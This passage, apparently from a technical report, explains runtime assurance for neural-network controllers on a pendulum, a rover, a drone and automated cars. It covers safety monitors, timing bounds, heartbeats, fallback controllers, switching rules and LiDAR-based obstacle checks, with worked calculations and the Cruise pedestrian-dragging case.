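| Pendulum: full exchange with Linux, including the neural network | 0.289 to 3.976 ms | 4 ms |
| Rover: round trip of a 64-byte message, without the neural network | 0.01 ms or less for over 99% of messages | 100 ms |

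On the pendulum, reading or writing a channel took less than 4 microseconds, so communication accounts for very little of the 3,976-microsecond maximum. Most of the time must come from Linux's scheduling, the network's computation and waiting between tasks. Nesti and colleagues caution that the total time can take up a significant part of a 4 ms period, whereas on the rover it hardly matters.

### Observed maximum and proven bound

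The drone's 9.5 ms is the longest delay that occurred in one hour, and a longer one is possible. If a setpoint arrives just after the monitor has read the channel, it waits almost 10 ms for the next run. Adding the higher-priority tasks and the monitor's own computation gives:

10 + 0.49 + 0.35 = 10.84 ms

The test covered roughly 100,000 setpoints, one every 34 ms, without reaching this value. If memory contention made the tasks 2.25 times slower, as happened to the image-corner program on the same board, the total would be about 11.9 ms.

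Even these figures are estimates, because they use measured execution times. To prove a bound, engineers need a justifiable limit on each task's execution time. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues point out in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that a tight limit is hard to find and a cautious one is usually far above normal running times.

The pendulum's result deserves more caution because its longest exchange took 3,976 microseconds, only 24 microseconds less than the period. If each control cycle provided one sample, the 10,000 samples cover just 40 seconds of operation, so they cannot rule out a longer exchange. Linux may well miss the limit during an hour of use. The design can tolerate this because the monitor checks whether a fresh command has arrived and uses the fallback controller if not.

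### Heartbeats and watchdogs

A receiver cannot count on being notified when the sender stops. Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Manual* lists this lack of notice among the conditions that users of its communication software must accept. The usual solution is a heartbeat, a value that the sender keeps changing while it runs, and a watchdog, a timer or task that reacts when the value stops changing.

On the drone, a Linux task writes two timestamps to the heartbeat channel every 4 ms. It updates the system timestamp on every run, but updates the application timestamp only when the tracking software has produced a new setpoint. Both timestamps stop advancing if Linux crashes, but only the application timestamp does if the neural accelerator hangs while Linux keeps running.

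The separate application timestamp is essential because the heartbeat task has the highest priority of the drone's four Linux application tasks. It can keep running when the camera, detection and tracking tasks get too little processor time. A monitor that checked only the system heartbeat would then miss that the drone was no longer receiving setpoints.

The two timestamps need different time limits. A limit of 12 ms is reasonable for the system timestamp, which changes every 4 ms. The same limit would cause a false alarm after every setpoint if applied to the application timestamp, because setpoints are at least 34 ms apart. The application timestamp's limit would have to be slightly more than 68 ms to tolerate one missing setpoint.

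A very short limit can do harm by triggering on brief, isolated delays. Bhattacharya and Chakraborty tested a controller that checked calls in groups of 20 and could move a task from Linux to the microcontroller if too many were late. When it waited for three bad groups in a row, it moved nothing in 30 simulated cases based on measured delays, which was correct because the microcontroller was slower. When it acted on the first bad group, it made harmful moves in seven cases, and in the worst one the 95th-percentile delay rose 177-fold. A drone's fallback is safer than that microcontroller, but needless switches would still interrupt the tracking.

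### The drone's fault test

The drone's builders tested the system heartbeat by causing a fault in Linux during flight, while the drone was turning left and right to follow a target without moving towards it. The checking task ran every 4 ms and raised the alarm after three readings in a row without a new timestamp.

For a checking period P and a threshold of N readings, the alarm comes between (N − 1) × P and N × P after the first missing heartbeat was due:

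- Shortest time: (3 − 1) × 4 ms = 8 ms
- Longest time: 3 × 4 ms = 12 ms

The first unchanged reading can come anywhere from almost immediately to 4 ms after the missing heartbeat was due. Two more readings follow at 4 ms intervals.

In the test, the fallback controller took over about 10 ms after the fault. It recorded the drone's heading, 36.3 degrees, and commanded the flight controller to hold that heading and keep the aircraft level. The drone turned slightly too far before settling. The builders attribute this to the drone's slow response when turning, which relies on small differences in motor torque.

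Without the fallback, the drone would have gone on spinning. If it had been flying forward, it could have continued until it hit something.

The test shows that the mechanism works, but one run does not establish the longest reaction time. If Linux crashes just after writing a heartbeat, up to 4 ms pass before the next one is due, so the alarm may come 16 ms after the crash. If the monitor and the flight controller respond only at their next scheduled runs, they can add delays of up to 10 ms and 4 ms respectively, plus about 1 ms of computation. The total is about 31 ms, three times the measured value. A drone turning at 90 degrees per second would still rotate less than 3 degrees in that time.

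### Lateness in Linux and in the safe domain

A late answer from Linux reduces performance but need not endanger the machine. The rover's safe domain repeatedly checks for the network's answer until it arrives or a timer expires. The timer has to leave enough time for the monitor, the fallback and the motor command. If these need at most 20 ms of the 100 ms cycle, the wait must end within 80 ms. Andersson, Klein and colleagues (2019) use a similar division in their scheduling model, where a task can have an untrusted part in a virtual machine and a trusted part under a separate scheduler.

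The fallback cannot protect against a delay in the safe domain, because the monitor and the fallback run there too. If the flight controller misses its 4 ms cycle, no other software on the chip can take its place. Some chips have a hardware watchdog that restarts the system when the software stops responding, but a drone would be without control during the restart.

The machine may still tolerate a few late cycles. Xu and colleagues describe two common policies for a missed deadline: keep the last command or set it to zero. For a drone's rotors, keeping the last command is clearly better for a few milliseconds, since a zero command would cut lift. Designers can also set limits on misses, such as no more than three in a row, and calculate how far the machine could stray from its intended path.

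A simplified calculation shows why the number of consecutive misses matters. Suppose a drone is level and not rotating when a gust gives it a constant angular acceleration of 10 radians per second squared, and the rotors do not correct it. After a time t, its tilt is:

tilt = ½ × 10 × t²

The tilt is less than 0.1 degrees after 16 ms and about 11 degrees after 200 ms. A brief delay may be harmless, but the error grows with the square of the time. A missed deadline is also more dangerous during a sharp manoeuvre than in steady flight. The safe domain therefore needs proven time limits, or at least a proven limit on consecutive missed deadlines, while for Linux, detecting lateness is enough.

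### What a heartbeat cannot detect

A heartbeat shows that a program is running, but gives no information about whether its output is correct. The following table applies the drone's two timestamps, together with the message checks above, to several faults:

| Event | System timestamp | Application timestamp | Message checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux crashes | Stops | Stops | Setpoint becomes too old |
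| Neural accelerator hangs | Continues | Stops | Setpoint becomes too old |
| Monitor reads a half-written setpoint | Continues | Continues | Checksum fails |
| Camera repeats an old image with a new timestamp | Continues | Continues | Pass |
| Attacker on Linux sends false setpoints within the limits | Continues | Continues | Pass |
| Patterned umbrella makes the target look far away | Continues | Continues | Pass |

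With the umbrella, both timestamps keep changing as the drone flies towards the person. An attacker on Linux can stop the real tracking software and keep the timestamps changing by writing them directly.

Better communication software would not solve this. The Eclipse S-CORE design states that communication software cannot improve the quality of the data it carries, and it leaves additional checks to the application. On the drone, the monitor performs those checks.

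## Choosing the fallback and deciding when to switch

Designers should choose the fallback before they write the switching rule, because the monitor has to hand over control while the fallback can still keep the system safe. If the monitor switches when a drone is 2 metres from a person, the fallback must be able to stop the drone in less than 2 metres.

The fallback does not have to do the main controller's job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. The drone's fallback only has to avoid hitting anyone. Because it does not have to find the person, it stays simple enough to verify.

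### What the fallback should do

| Fallback | Example | What it needs | When it is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise | Pendulum keeps its rod upright | Angles and speeds | The rod has already tilted too far for the motor to correct |
| Hover | Drone holds its place in the air | Tilt, and a position estimate to prevent drift | The battery runs low, or something moves towards the drone |
| Limit speed | Rover slows near walls | Distance to obstacles | The main controller steers into an obstacle anyway |
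| Stop | Rover or car brakes | Working brakes | The machine stops somewhere dangerous |
| Reach a safe place | Car pulls over to the shoulder | Position, a path and a view of the surroundings | The sensors or software it relies on have failed |

Reaching a safe place usually gives the best result, but it needs the most information, so it is the option most likely to be unavailable after a fault. Even stopping to hover takes space. A drone flying at 5 m/s that can slow down at 3 m/s² travels about 4.2 metres before it stops.

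The choice also depends on whether the machine may stop at all. A fail-safe system may shut down or stop when something breaks, while a fail-operational system has to keep working. The rover can be fail-safe, but a drone has to keep flying until it has landed. Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020) write in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* that traditional car systems only had to be fail-safe, but that automated driving needs fail-operational systems, especially at the levels where the driver need not watch the road. According to earlier work they cite, finding a safe place to stop could take several minutes, so the fallback's sensors, power supply and software have to last that long.

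### The pendulum's region of attraction

The pendulum has the most clearly defined switching rule of the Pisa group's prototypes. Its state x consists of the angles of the arm and the rod and the speeds at which they change. The fallback multiplies each deviation from the upright position by a fixed number and adds the results to get the motor command.

The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the fallback eventually brings the rod back upright and keeps it there. For the pendulum, this is the recoverable set. Other machines need a stricter definition, because a robot could leave the pavement, cross the road and still return to its path. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) therefore also requires the machine to stay within its safety limits throughout the recovery.

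There is no formula for the exact region of a nonlinear machine like the pendulum. Nesti and colleagues approximate it from the inside with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that contains every state for which

xᵀPx < 1

P is a 4×4 matrix that determines how far the ellipsoid extends in each direction. An optimisation program searches for the P that gives the ellipsoid the largest volume. The theory treats xᵀPx as a kind of energy. If the fallback makes this energy fall from every state in the ellipsoid, a system that starts inside the ellipsoid stays there.

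For example, suppose the only two variables are the rod's angle in radians and its rate in radians per second, and P has 25 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The result, which Nesti and colleagues call the instability index, is then 25 × angle² + 4 × rate².

| Angle | Rate | Calculation | Index | Monitor's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 + 0.36 | 0.61 | Leaves the network in control |
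| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.25 + 0.81 | 1.06 | Switches to the fallback |
| 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.04 + 0.04 | 0.08 | Returns control to the network |

The angle is the same in the first two rows, so a simple limit on the angle would treat them the same. The monitor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control when the index falls below 0.1, a value that Nesti and colleagues chose by experiment.

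If the ellipsoid is too large, the monitor will miss hazards by accepting states that the fallback cannot recover from. Nesti and colleagues looked for such states by simulating the fallback from many points on the boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. They found none, but they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. If they had found some, they could have lowered the switching threshold below 1.

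### Checking the next state

The pendulum's monitor checks only whether the fallback could recover the rod from its current state. If it could, the network's command goes to the motor for another cycle, and a bad command can do a lot of damage in that time.

Suppose the angle is 0.1 and the rate 0.3, so the index is 0.61. The network then pushes the rod hard in the wrong direction, accelerating it by 40 rad/s² for one control cycle of 4 ms:

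- New rate: 0.3 + 40 × 0.004 = 0.46
- New angle: 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.004 + ½ × 40 × 0.004² ≈ 0.1015
- New index: 25 × 0.1015² + 4 × 0.46² ≈ 1.10

A monitor that predicts the next state rejects this command, while one that checks only the current state accepts it and reacts when the index is already 1.10. The delay is harmless if the true region extends well beyond the ellipsoid. Otherwise, the fallback may take over too late to recover the rod.

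Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed stability requires the prediction. They left it out because time and computing resources were tight, the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true region, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They advise designers of other systems to account for the problem. The ellipsoid's size is a fair reason to omit the prediction for a laboratory pendulum. The time argument is less convincing, since calculating the index took less than 0.4 microseconds of a 2 ms period, and predicting one step with a linear model would add only about 20 multiplications.

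The accuracy of a prediction also depends on its model. Jäger and colleagues tested this with a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They injected faults into the main controller, which in the simulations meant reversing its turns. The monitor predicted where the current command would take the robot and switched to the fallback if the fallback could not recover the robot from there. In a simulation that used the same equations as the monitor, predicting one 50 ms step was enough, and the largest deviation in 4,000 runs was 0.98 metres. They then tried a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally the real robot on circular tracks.

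| Prediction | Largest deviation, realistic simulation | Largest deviation, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The monitor's equations left out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration. Having the monitor look further ahead compensates by triggering the switch to the fallback earlier, but the number of steps is chosen by trial and error rather than proved sufficient. In the realistic simulation, 10 steps seemed to be enough, but the real robot broke the limit three times with that setting. Jäger and colleagues later used 12 steps to drive an urban course with a learned controller, although only 15 had kept the robot within the limit in every earlier test. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path in three runs, which is encouraging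 but limited evidence.

### The rover's zones and its stopping distance

A corridor in which a box may suddenly appear is hard to describe with equations, so Nesti and colleagues instead defined three zones for the rover by the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured straight ahead and at 45 degrees to each side. The fallback limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover, and a human operator has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

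The zones have to be large enough for the rover to brake from its top speed of about 3 m/s. For a speed v, a reaction time t and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is:

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Assume a deceleration of 2 m/s² and a reaction time of 100 ms, which is one period of the LiDAR:

3 × 0.1 + 3² / (2 × 2) = 0.3 + 2.25 = 2.55 metres

If the obstacle appears just after a scan and the response takes most of another cycle, the reaction time approaches 200 ms and the stopping distance approaches 2.85 metres. If a slippery floor limits the rover's deceleration to 1 m/s², the stopping distance is 4.8 metres even with the shorter reaction time. Better tyres would therefore reduce the stopping distance much more than a faster sensor would.

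The same assumptions give a size for each zone, working outwards from the obstacle:

- Stopping from 1 m/s takes 0.35 metres, so the innermost zone has to start there.
- Slowing from 1.5 to 1 m/s takes another 0.46 metres, so the middle zone starts at 0.81 metres.
- Slowing from 3 to 1.5 m/s takes another 1.99 metres, so the outermost zone starts at 2.80 metres.

The graded response starts only 0.25 metres earlier than a single full stop would, and it lets the rover pass slowly near a wall. The builders set the real thresholds by experiment because the rover slides on the corridor floor.

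They deliberately made the side zones smaller because the corridor is only about 2 metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false alarms. They argue that the smaller zones are still sufficient because the network's output cannot exceed 1 m/s. This makes the safety argument depend on the network, and an attacker on Linux can send any speed. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that if the safety argument rests on the monitor alone, developers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the argument, but that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for this. A simple remedy on the rover would be for the safe domain to enforce the 1 m/s limit itself whenever the rover is in a narrow corridor.

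### Reachability analysis

A monitor can also consider every command the network might send, instead of predicting the result of only one. Reachability analysis calculates all the states the machine could be in after a given time, and it can include uncertainty about the measurements and the model of the machine.

Suppose the rover is 2 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s, and the network can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s². After 0.1 seconds, the worst reachable state is:

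- Distance left: 2 − (1 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1²) = 1.89 metres
- Speed: 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 m/s
- Stopping distance from that speed: 1.2 × 0.1 + 1.2² / 4 = 0.48 metres

The fallback could still stop in time, so the monitor can leave the network in control for another cycle whatever it commands.

With more variables, the reachable set becomes curved, and programs usually enclose it in simpler shapes such as boxes. Each enclosure includes some states that the machine cannot reach, and the excess grows with every step. Engineers call this the wrapping effect, and it causes false alarms. Tighter shapes take longer to compute, and a monitor that finishes too late cannot protect the machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes real-time methods that work within a fixed limit on computation, but according to Jäger and colleagues, tight methods for nonlinear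 machines are usually too slow to run during operation.

Their own design computes the recoverable set in advance. It divides the possible bends of the path into ranges and, for each range, finds the deviations and headings from which the fallback can recover. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. While the vehicle is driving, the monitor looks up only the ranges that match the path ahead. The recoverable set is larger as a result, because the monitor can ignore sharp bends elsewhere on the route.

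On the real robot, a decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most, out of a 50 ms cycle. Jäger and colleagues describe this as suitable for embedded computers with limited resources, but they measured it on an Intel Core i7. Even on that processor, the longest decision would have exceeded the pendulum monitor's 2 ms period. Jäger and colleagues also say the gap between the average and maximum times needs formal timing analysis.

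The robot had two versions of the fallback, a slow one with a larger recoverable set and a fast one that recovers sooner. The monitor can leave the main controller in charge as long as at least one version could take over. This gave a small gain in the simplest simulation, where the main controller kept control up to an average deviation of 0.44 metres, compared with 0.41 metres for the slow version alone and 0.39 metres for the fast one. On the real robot with a 10-step prediction, only the combination broke the limit, in cases where the system switched straight to the fast version. Every extra fallback adds more transitions like this to test.

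### Preventing rapid switching

If the pendulum's monitor returned control as soon as the index fell below 1, the two controllers might alternate every few milliseconds. The fallback would bring the index down to 0.99, then the network would push it back up to 1.01. This chattering wears out actuators, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make the machine unstable.

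Using different thresholds for leaving the network and returning to it is called hysteresis. The gap between 1 and 0.1 allows the network some errors before the next switch. Designers can also set a dwell time, the minimum time a controller must stay active. A dwell time should delay only the return to the network, because delaying a switch to the fallback could let the machine leave the recoverable set.

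A wider gap delays the return to the main controller. If the fallback reduces the index exponentially with a time constant of 0.5 seconds, the index takes 1.15 seconds to fall from 1 to 0.1 but only 0.35 seconds to fall to 0.5. The delay matters little for a pendulum, but a drone may lose sight of the person it is following.

A gap between the return threshold and the switching boundary may already exist for other reasons. Jäger and colleagues varied their return threshold between 80% and 100% of an inner region around the path and found no systematic effect on the robot's deviation. According to them, the recoverable set comfortably covers this inner region, so a robot that has just returned to the main controller is not close to the switching boundary.

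### What a cautious boundary costs

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of false alarms in a driving simulator. They made the main software miss a parked obstacle by replaying commands from an empty road. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the unprotected car crashed in all 10 runs, while cars with a LiDAR-based safety layer always stopped in time. They then moved the obstacle to the next lane, where it was no threat.

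| Design | Collisions | Runs that reached the end of the route |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Full stop for any nearby obstacle | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Response depends on the obstacle's lane | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The third design brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest. The simulation exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because each run ended when the car braked to a stop, whereas a real car could have driven on.

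The lane information comes from the same neural network that the safety layer is supposed to guard against. Bansal and colleagues prove that using it does not weaken the protection against a missed obstacle, provided that lane detection works and does not depend on obstacle detection. If both fail together, the probability of an accident rises from f1 for the full-stop design to f1 + f2 × f3 − f1 × f2 × f3 for the graded one. Here f1 is the probability that a lane error causes an accident directly, f2 the probability that an unguarded obstacle error does, and f3 the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer.

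The additional risk depends on the values of f1, f2 and f3, although Bansal and colleagues call it marginal. With f1 = 0.1, f2 = 0.9 and f3 = 0.5, the probability rises from 10% to about 50%. In the two-domain design, an attacker who controls Linux can falsify the lane and obstacle data at the same time, so the safe domain should not relax its response because of lane data from Linux.

Their other proposal avoids this problem. Before overriding a command, the safety layer sends the main software information about the obstacle it missed and requests a new plan. It executes the new plan only if the plan passes the same check, and otherwise brakes. In a separate simulation with a planner that could accept such information, 29 of 39 runs reached the end of the route. The approach suits the two-domain design well because the safe domain never has to rely on an unchecked plan. However, waiting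 for a new plan uses up stopping distance, so the safety layer must send the request before the car reaches the point where it has to brake.

### Correcting or blending commands

A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible instead of replacing the controller. The rover's speed limits are a very simple filter. More general filters solve an optimisation problem in every cycle to find the nearest safe command. According to Jäger and colleagues, the time this takes is hard to bound for some types of machine, and the problem may have no solution when several limits conflict. Filters can also chatter when the machine stays close to a boundary.

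Blending takes a weighted average of two commands. Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues, in *Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots*, tried it on a one-tenth-scale car, for which they had no verified fallback. A neural network steered well on straights. A supervisor based on conventional image processing did better in bends, but it recognised the type of track segment correctly only 89.6% of the time and could only steer straight ahead or 30 degrees to either side. When the two disagreed by more than a set amount, the car slowed down and used:

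steering = 0.8 × network + 0.2 × supervisor

If the network steers straight ahead and the supervisor's command is 30 degrees right, the car turns 6 degrees right. In a second version, the car learned by trial and error how to adjust the weights and the speed to the track. The car left the track 40% less often with fixed weights than with the network alone, and 60% less often with learned weights. Both versions took about 130 ms per decision instead of 80 ms.

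Blending the two controllers' commands with fixed weights helps a car whose controllers are both unreliable, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Ramakrishna and colleagues tuned the weights for one track. The average of two safe commands can also be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, equal weights send the car into the tree. Blending is an especially poor choice for the two-domain design because the rich domain always keeps some control of the actuators. If its commands had a weight of 0.8, an attacker on Linux would determine most of the steering even after the monitor had noticed a disagreement.

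### Several fallbacks in layers

A fallback can also fail or lose the sensors it depends on. Fu and colleagues designed a system for automated cars with several fallbacks, each needing less equipment than the one before. Hypervisors separate the driving functions on the main chips, and each virtual machine and each chip has its own monitor. A separate safety controller has its own sensors and its own network connection to the brakes and steering.

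| Mode | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Nothing | The main software drives |
| Detour | Safety controller or its sensors | The main software drives to the nearest repair shop |
| Comfort Stop | Part of the main driving system, or the car has left the conditions it was designed for | The safety controller pulls over gently |
| Safe Stop | The main network, or the monitor on the chip that controls the car | The safety controller cuts that chip's power, then pulls over quickly or stops in the lane |
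| Emergency Stop | Parts of both the main and the safety system | The main chip's monitor brakes without using any sensors |

The safety controller cuts the power before a Safe Stop because a faulty chip might otherwise keep sending commands to the brakes and steering.

Fu and colleagues give an example with three faults in a row. A sensor fails, and then the monitor in the same virtual machine fails before reporting it. The chip's monitor detects that this monitor has gone silent and shuts down the virtual machine, and the safety controller begins a Comfort Stop. When the safety controller also fails, the chip's monitor applies the brakes.

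Tests can cover only a small share of so many combinations. Fu and colleagues described each component as a state machine and used a model checker, a program that examines every sequence of events the model allows, to check five requirements. One was that exactly one working component controls the car at any time. The final model had over a billion states.

After running for more than ten days, the checker found a deadlock in an earlier version. The safety controller had filled the main network with reports about a broken sensor and then failed. The chip's monitor waited for space on the same network to send the command for Detour, but no space opened up because the monitor did not read the reports while it waited. The deadlock appeared only when the network could hold three waiting messages, and the same design had passed every check with room for one or two. Road tests would probably have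 missed it. Designers of a two-domain system could check their own switching logic in the same way.

The proof covers the switching logic but not the manoeuvres. The model assumes that monitors detect every fault, that mode changes take no time, that the power supply and the safety controller's network never fail, and that a car is safe as soon as it enters Safe Stop or Emergency Stop. It also allows only combinations of faults that leave some fallback available.

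A drone can use a simpler version of this scheme. If the network fails, the drone hovers. If it also loses its position estimate, it stays level and descends. If the battery runs low, it lands regardless of the other two conditions. The battery condition needs planning, because a drone flying safely over a lake may not have enough charge to reach the shore. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a check for cars that would suit this case. It tests whether a command still allows the vehicle to complete its route, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

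### A fallback manoeuvre that injured a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked too late and ran her over. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, reports that about 0.05 seconds after stopping, the taxi began to pull over to get out of the traffic, with the pedestrian still underneath. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres) before it stopped because its wheels were slipping. She survived with severe injuries.

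According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the immediate cause was that the software mistook this frontal collision for a side collision. It was designed to pull over or stay put depending on the type of collision. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and stated that the updated version would have kept the taxi where it was. The company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 to 100 million miles. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator is mainly about what the company told the authorities, but it also confirms the pullover and the distance.

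The taxi was already stationary, so pulling over could reduce the risk only if the road around and underneath it was clear. The perception software had to check this just after losing track of the pedestrian. Her legs were partly visible to a side camera, but the software did not recognise them. The taxi had requested guidance from remote staff but did not wait for an answer. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pullover because of public criticism of taxis that blocked traffic.

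The accident shows the danger of ranking fallbacks in a fixed order with "reach a safe place" at the top, although it was not a test of Simplex. A fallback that moves the machine should start only if sensors unaffected by the original fault confirm that the way is clear. After any contact with a person or an unknown object, the machine should stay still until a human has checked. The rover's innermost zone already requires an operator's acknowledgement after every stop.

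### Restarting the rich domain and trusting it again

The fallback has to control the machine until the rich domain has restarted. *Toward resilient autonomous driving* (Lucchetti, Graczyk and Völp, 2023) reports that restarting only Apollo's perception module took about 3.7 seconds, largely because it had to load its networks into GPU memory. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 74 metres in that time. Restarting all of Linux would add its boot time.

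Lucchetti and colleagues tried to keep the car driving during the restart. Apollo predicts the movements of surrounding road users for the next 8 seconds, so they stored these predictions and used them in place of new observations. Before reusing them, the system checked that recent observations formed a continuous sequence, because sudden jumps could indicate a fault or a false signal. It also checked that the scene was predictable enough, given the speed of the car and the distance and speed of everyone nearby. In a simulation of light traffic, the car drove on without disruption. When the restart began one second before a busy junction, the system rejected the stored predictions, and the car stopped until perception was working again.

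The method can prevent unnecessary stops, but it should not replace the fallback. A child who runs into the road after the restart begins does not appear in any stored prediction. An attacker could also have produced smooth, false observations before the restart. Lucchetti and colleagues describe their evaluation as qualitative and limit full recovery to fairly predictable situations.

Deciding when to return control is harder than deciding when to take it away. The pendulum's rule looks only at the state of the machine, which is enough after a push or an occasional bad command. It isn't enough after an attack. A compromised network could wait until the index falls below 0.1, take control, push the rod to the boundary and repeat this indefinitely. The rod would stay up if the fallback worked each time, but a drone in the same situation would never complete its task. A monitor in the safe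 domain could therefore require all of the following before it trusts the rich domain again:

1. The machine is well inside the recoverable set, and not just across the boundary.
2. The rich domain has restarted from a trusted copy if an attack or corrupted software may have caused the switch.
3. The safe domain has discarded all messages from before the restart, and new ones have arrived on time for a set period.
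4. During that period, the network has calculated commands without controlling the actuators, and all of them would have passed the monitor's checks.
5. The number of recent switches is below a limit. Above it, the fallback keeps control until the machine has landed or stopped.
6. A human has agreed, if the machine touched something or if nobody knows why the switch occurred.

The safe domain has to store the switch count and the human's approval in its own memory. Otherwise, restarting Linux would erase them and an attacker could forge them.

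## Checking what the perception network reports

The monitors on the pendulum and the rover can check the machine's state because the safe domain measures that state itself. For a car or drone in open surroundings, the state includes the position of everything it might hit. If the network supplies those positions, the monitor cannot detect any obstacle that the network misses.

Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s towards a lorry parked 30 metres ahead. The network misses the lorry and reports that the nearest obstacle is 80 metres away. The monitor assumes a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 7.5 m/s², so it calculates this stopping distance:

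15 × 0.1 + 15² / (2 × 7.5) = 16.5 metres

The network reports 80 metres of free road, far more than the car needs to stop, so the monitor leaves the network in control. When the car is 16.5 metres from the lorry, the last point at which it can stop in time, the network still reports 66.5 metres. Nothing in the data looks wrong before the collision, because the message is recent, its checksum is correct, and the reported distance shrinks exactly as expected from the car's speed.

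*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) explains why monitoring perception is harder than monitoring ordinary software. A software monitor can usually read the system's true state and compare it with a rule, but a perception monitor has no way to look up whether an object really exists while the car is driving. It has to check indirectly, by comparing the network's output with another sensor, with physical laws or other background knowledge, or with earlier frames, or by examining the network's internal calculations.

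### Perception Simplex: a second detector without a neural network

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three of them, the driving software did not detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash attenuator in the car's path. In the fourth, the software reclassified a pedestrian and then ignored the person. They caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes, but the pattern led them to focus on one type of fault, in which the network misses an obstacle entirely.

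The design runs a second detector alongside the normal driving software, which was Apollo in the prototype. The second detector can be simple because avoiding a collision takes less information than driving does. It does not need to identify obstacles, and it needs an obstacle's height only if the car might fit underneath. It can also ignore anything completely hidden behind an obstacle it has already detected. Overestimating a distance can cause a crash, while underestimating it only makes the car too cautious, so the design needs a firm limit on overestimates.

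The detector is Depth Clustering, a published algorithm for LiDAR data that uses geometry instead of learned weights. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which it took 40 ms per scan on one processor core of a Jetson Xavier. This makes a safe domain without a GPU plausible.

A rotating LiDAR sends out beams in vertical columns. The algorithm starts with the lowest beam in a column, which it assumes hits the road, and works upwards:

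1. It draws a line from each measured point to the next and calculates the line's angle to the horizontal. The angle is about 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright surface.
2. If the angle changes by more than a threshold, here 10°, the upper point belongs to an obstacle.
3. Every point above it in the column then counts as part of an obstacle too.

If two beams hit an upright obstacle, detection is certain. The angle from the last road point to the first point on the obstacle is α, and the angle from there to the second point is 90°. The two changes in angle are therefore α and 90° − α, and at least one of them is 45° or more. If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on whether α exceeds 10°.

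The height of a beam at distance D is the sensor's height minus D times the tangent of the beam's downward angle. This relates an obstacle's height to the distance at which the LiDAR is sure to detect it. One example is a sensor mounted at 2.184 metres, as in the recordings that Bansal and colleagues used, with beams assumed to be 0.3° apart and an obstacle 0.3 metres high on the road.

| Distance to obstacle | Height of the lowest beam that reaches it | Height of the next beam | Result |
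|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.09 m | 0.24 m | Two hits, certain detection |
| 60 m | 0.09 m | 0.40 m | One hit with α of about 0.9°, missed |

Bansal and colleagues prove this relationship for the basic case and extend it to sloping obstacles, obstacles with a gap underneath, changes in the road's gradient and noisy measurements. They then draw a straight line above the calculated minimum heights to get a simple rule for the obstacle height the detector is certain to find at each distance. No comparable rule exists for the neural networks in such cars.

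While the car is driving, the safety software repeats these steps whenever either detector delivers new results:

1. Take each obstacle that the LiDAR algorithm has found, and check whether the network's list of objects covers it.
2. If not, calculate everywhere the obstacle could move before the car could stop, given its position, speed and maximum acceleration.
3. If that area overlaps the car's planned path, apply the brakes. Otherwise, leave the driving software in control.

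### From detection distance to a speed limit

The detector helps only if the car can stop within the distance at which it finds the obstacle. Let D be that distance minus a safety margin, v the speed, a the braking deceleration and L the longest delay before braking starts. At the highest safe speed, D equals the stopping distance:

D = vL + v² / (2a)

Multiplying by 2a and rearranging gives a quadratic equation:

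v² + 2aLv − 2aD = 0

Its positive solution is the speed limit:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

The published formula puts the final aL under the root sign by mistake, but the equation it comes from is correct.

Bansal and colleagues calculate a limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for their simulated car, using a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 seconds. The value of D that this implies is:

17.71 × 0.01 + 17.71² / (2 × 7.5) ≈ 21.1 metres

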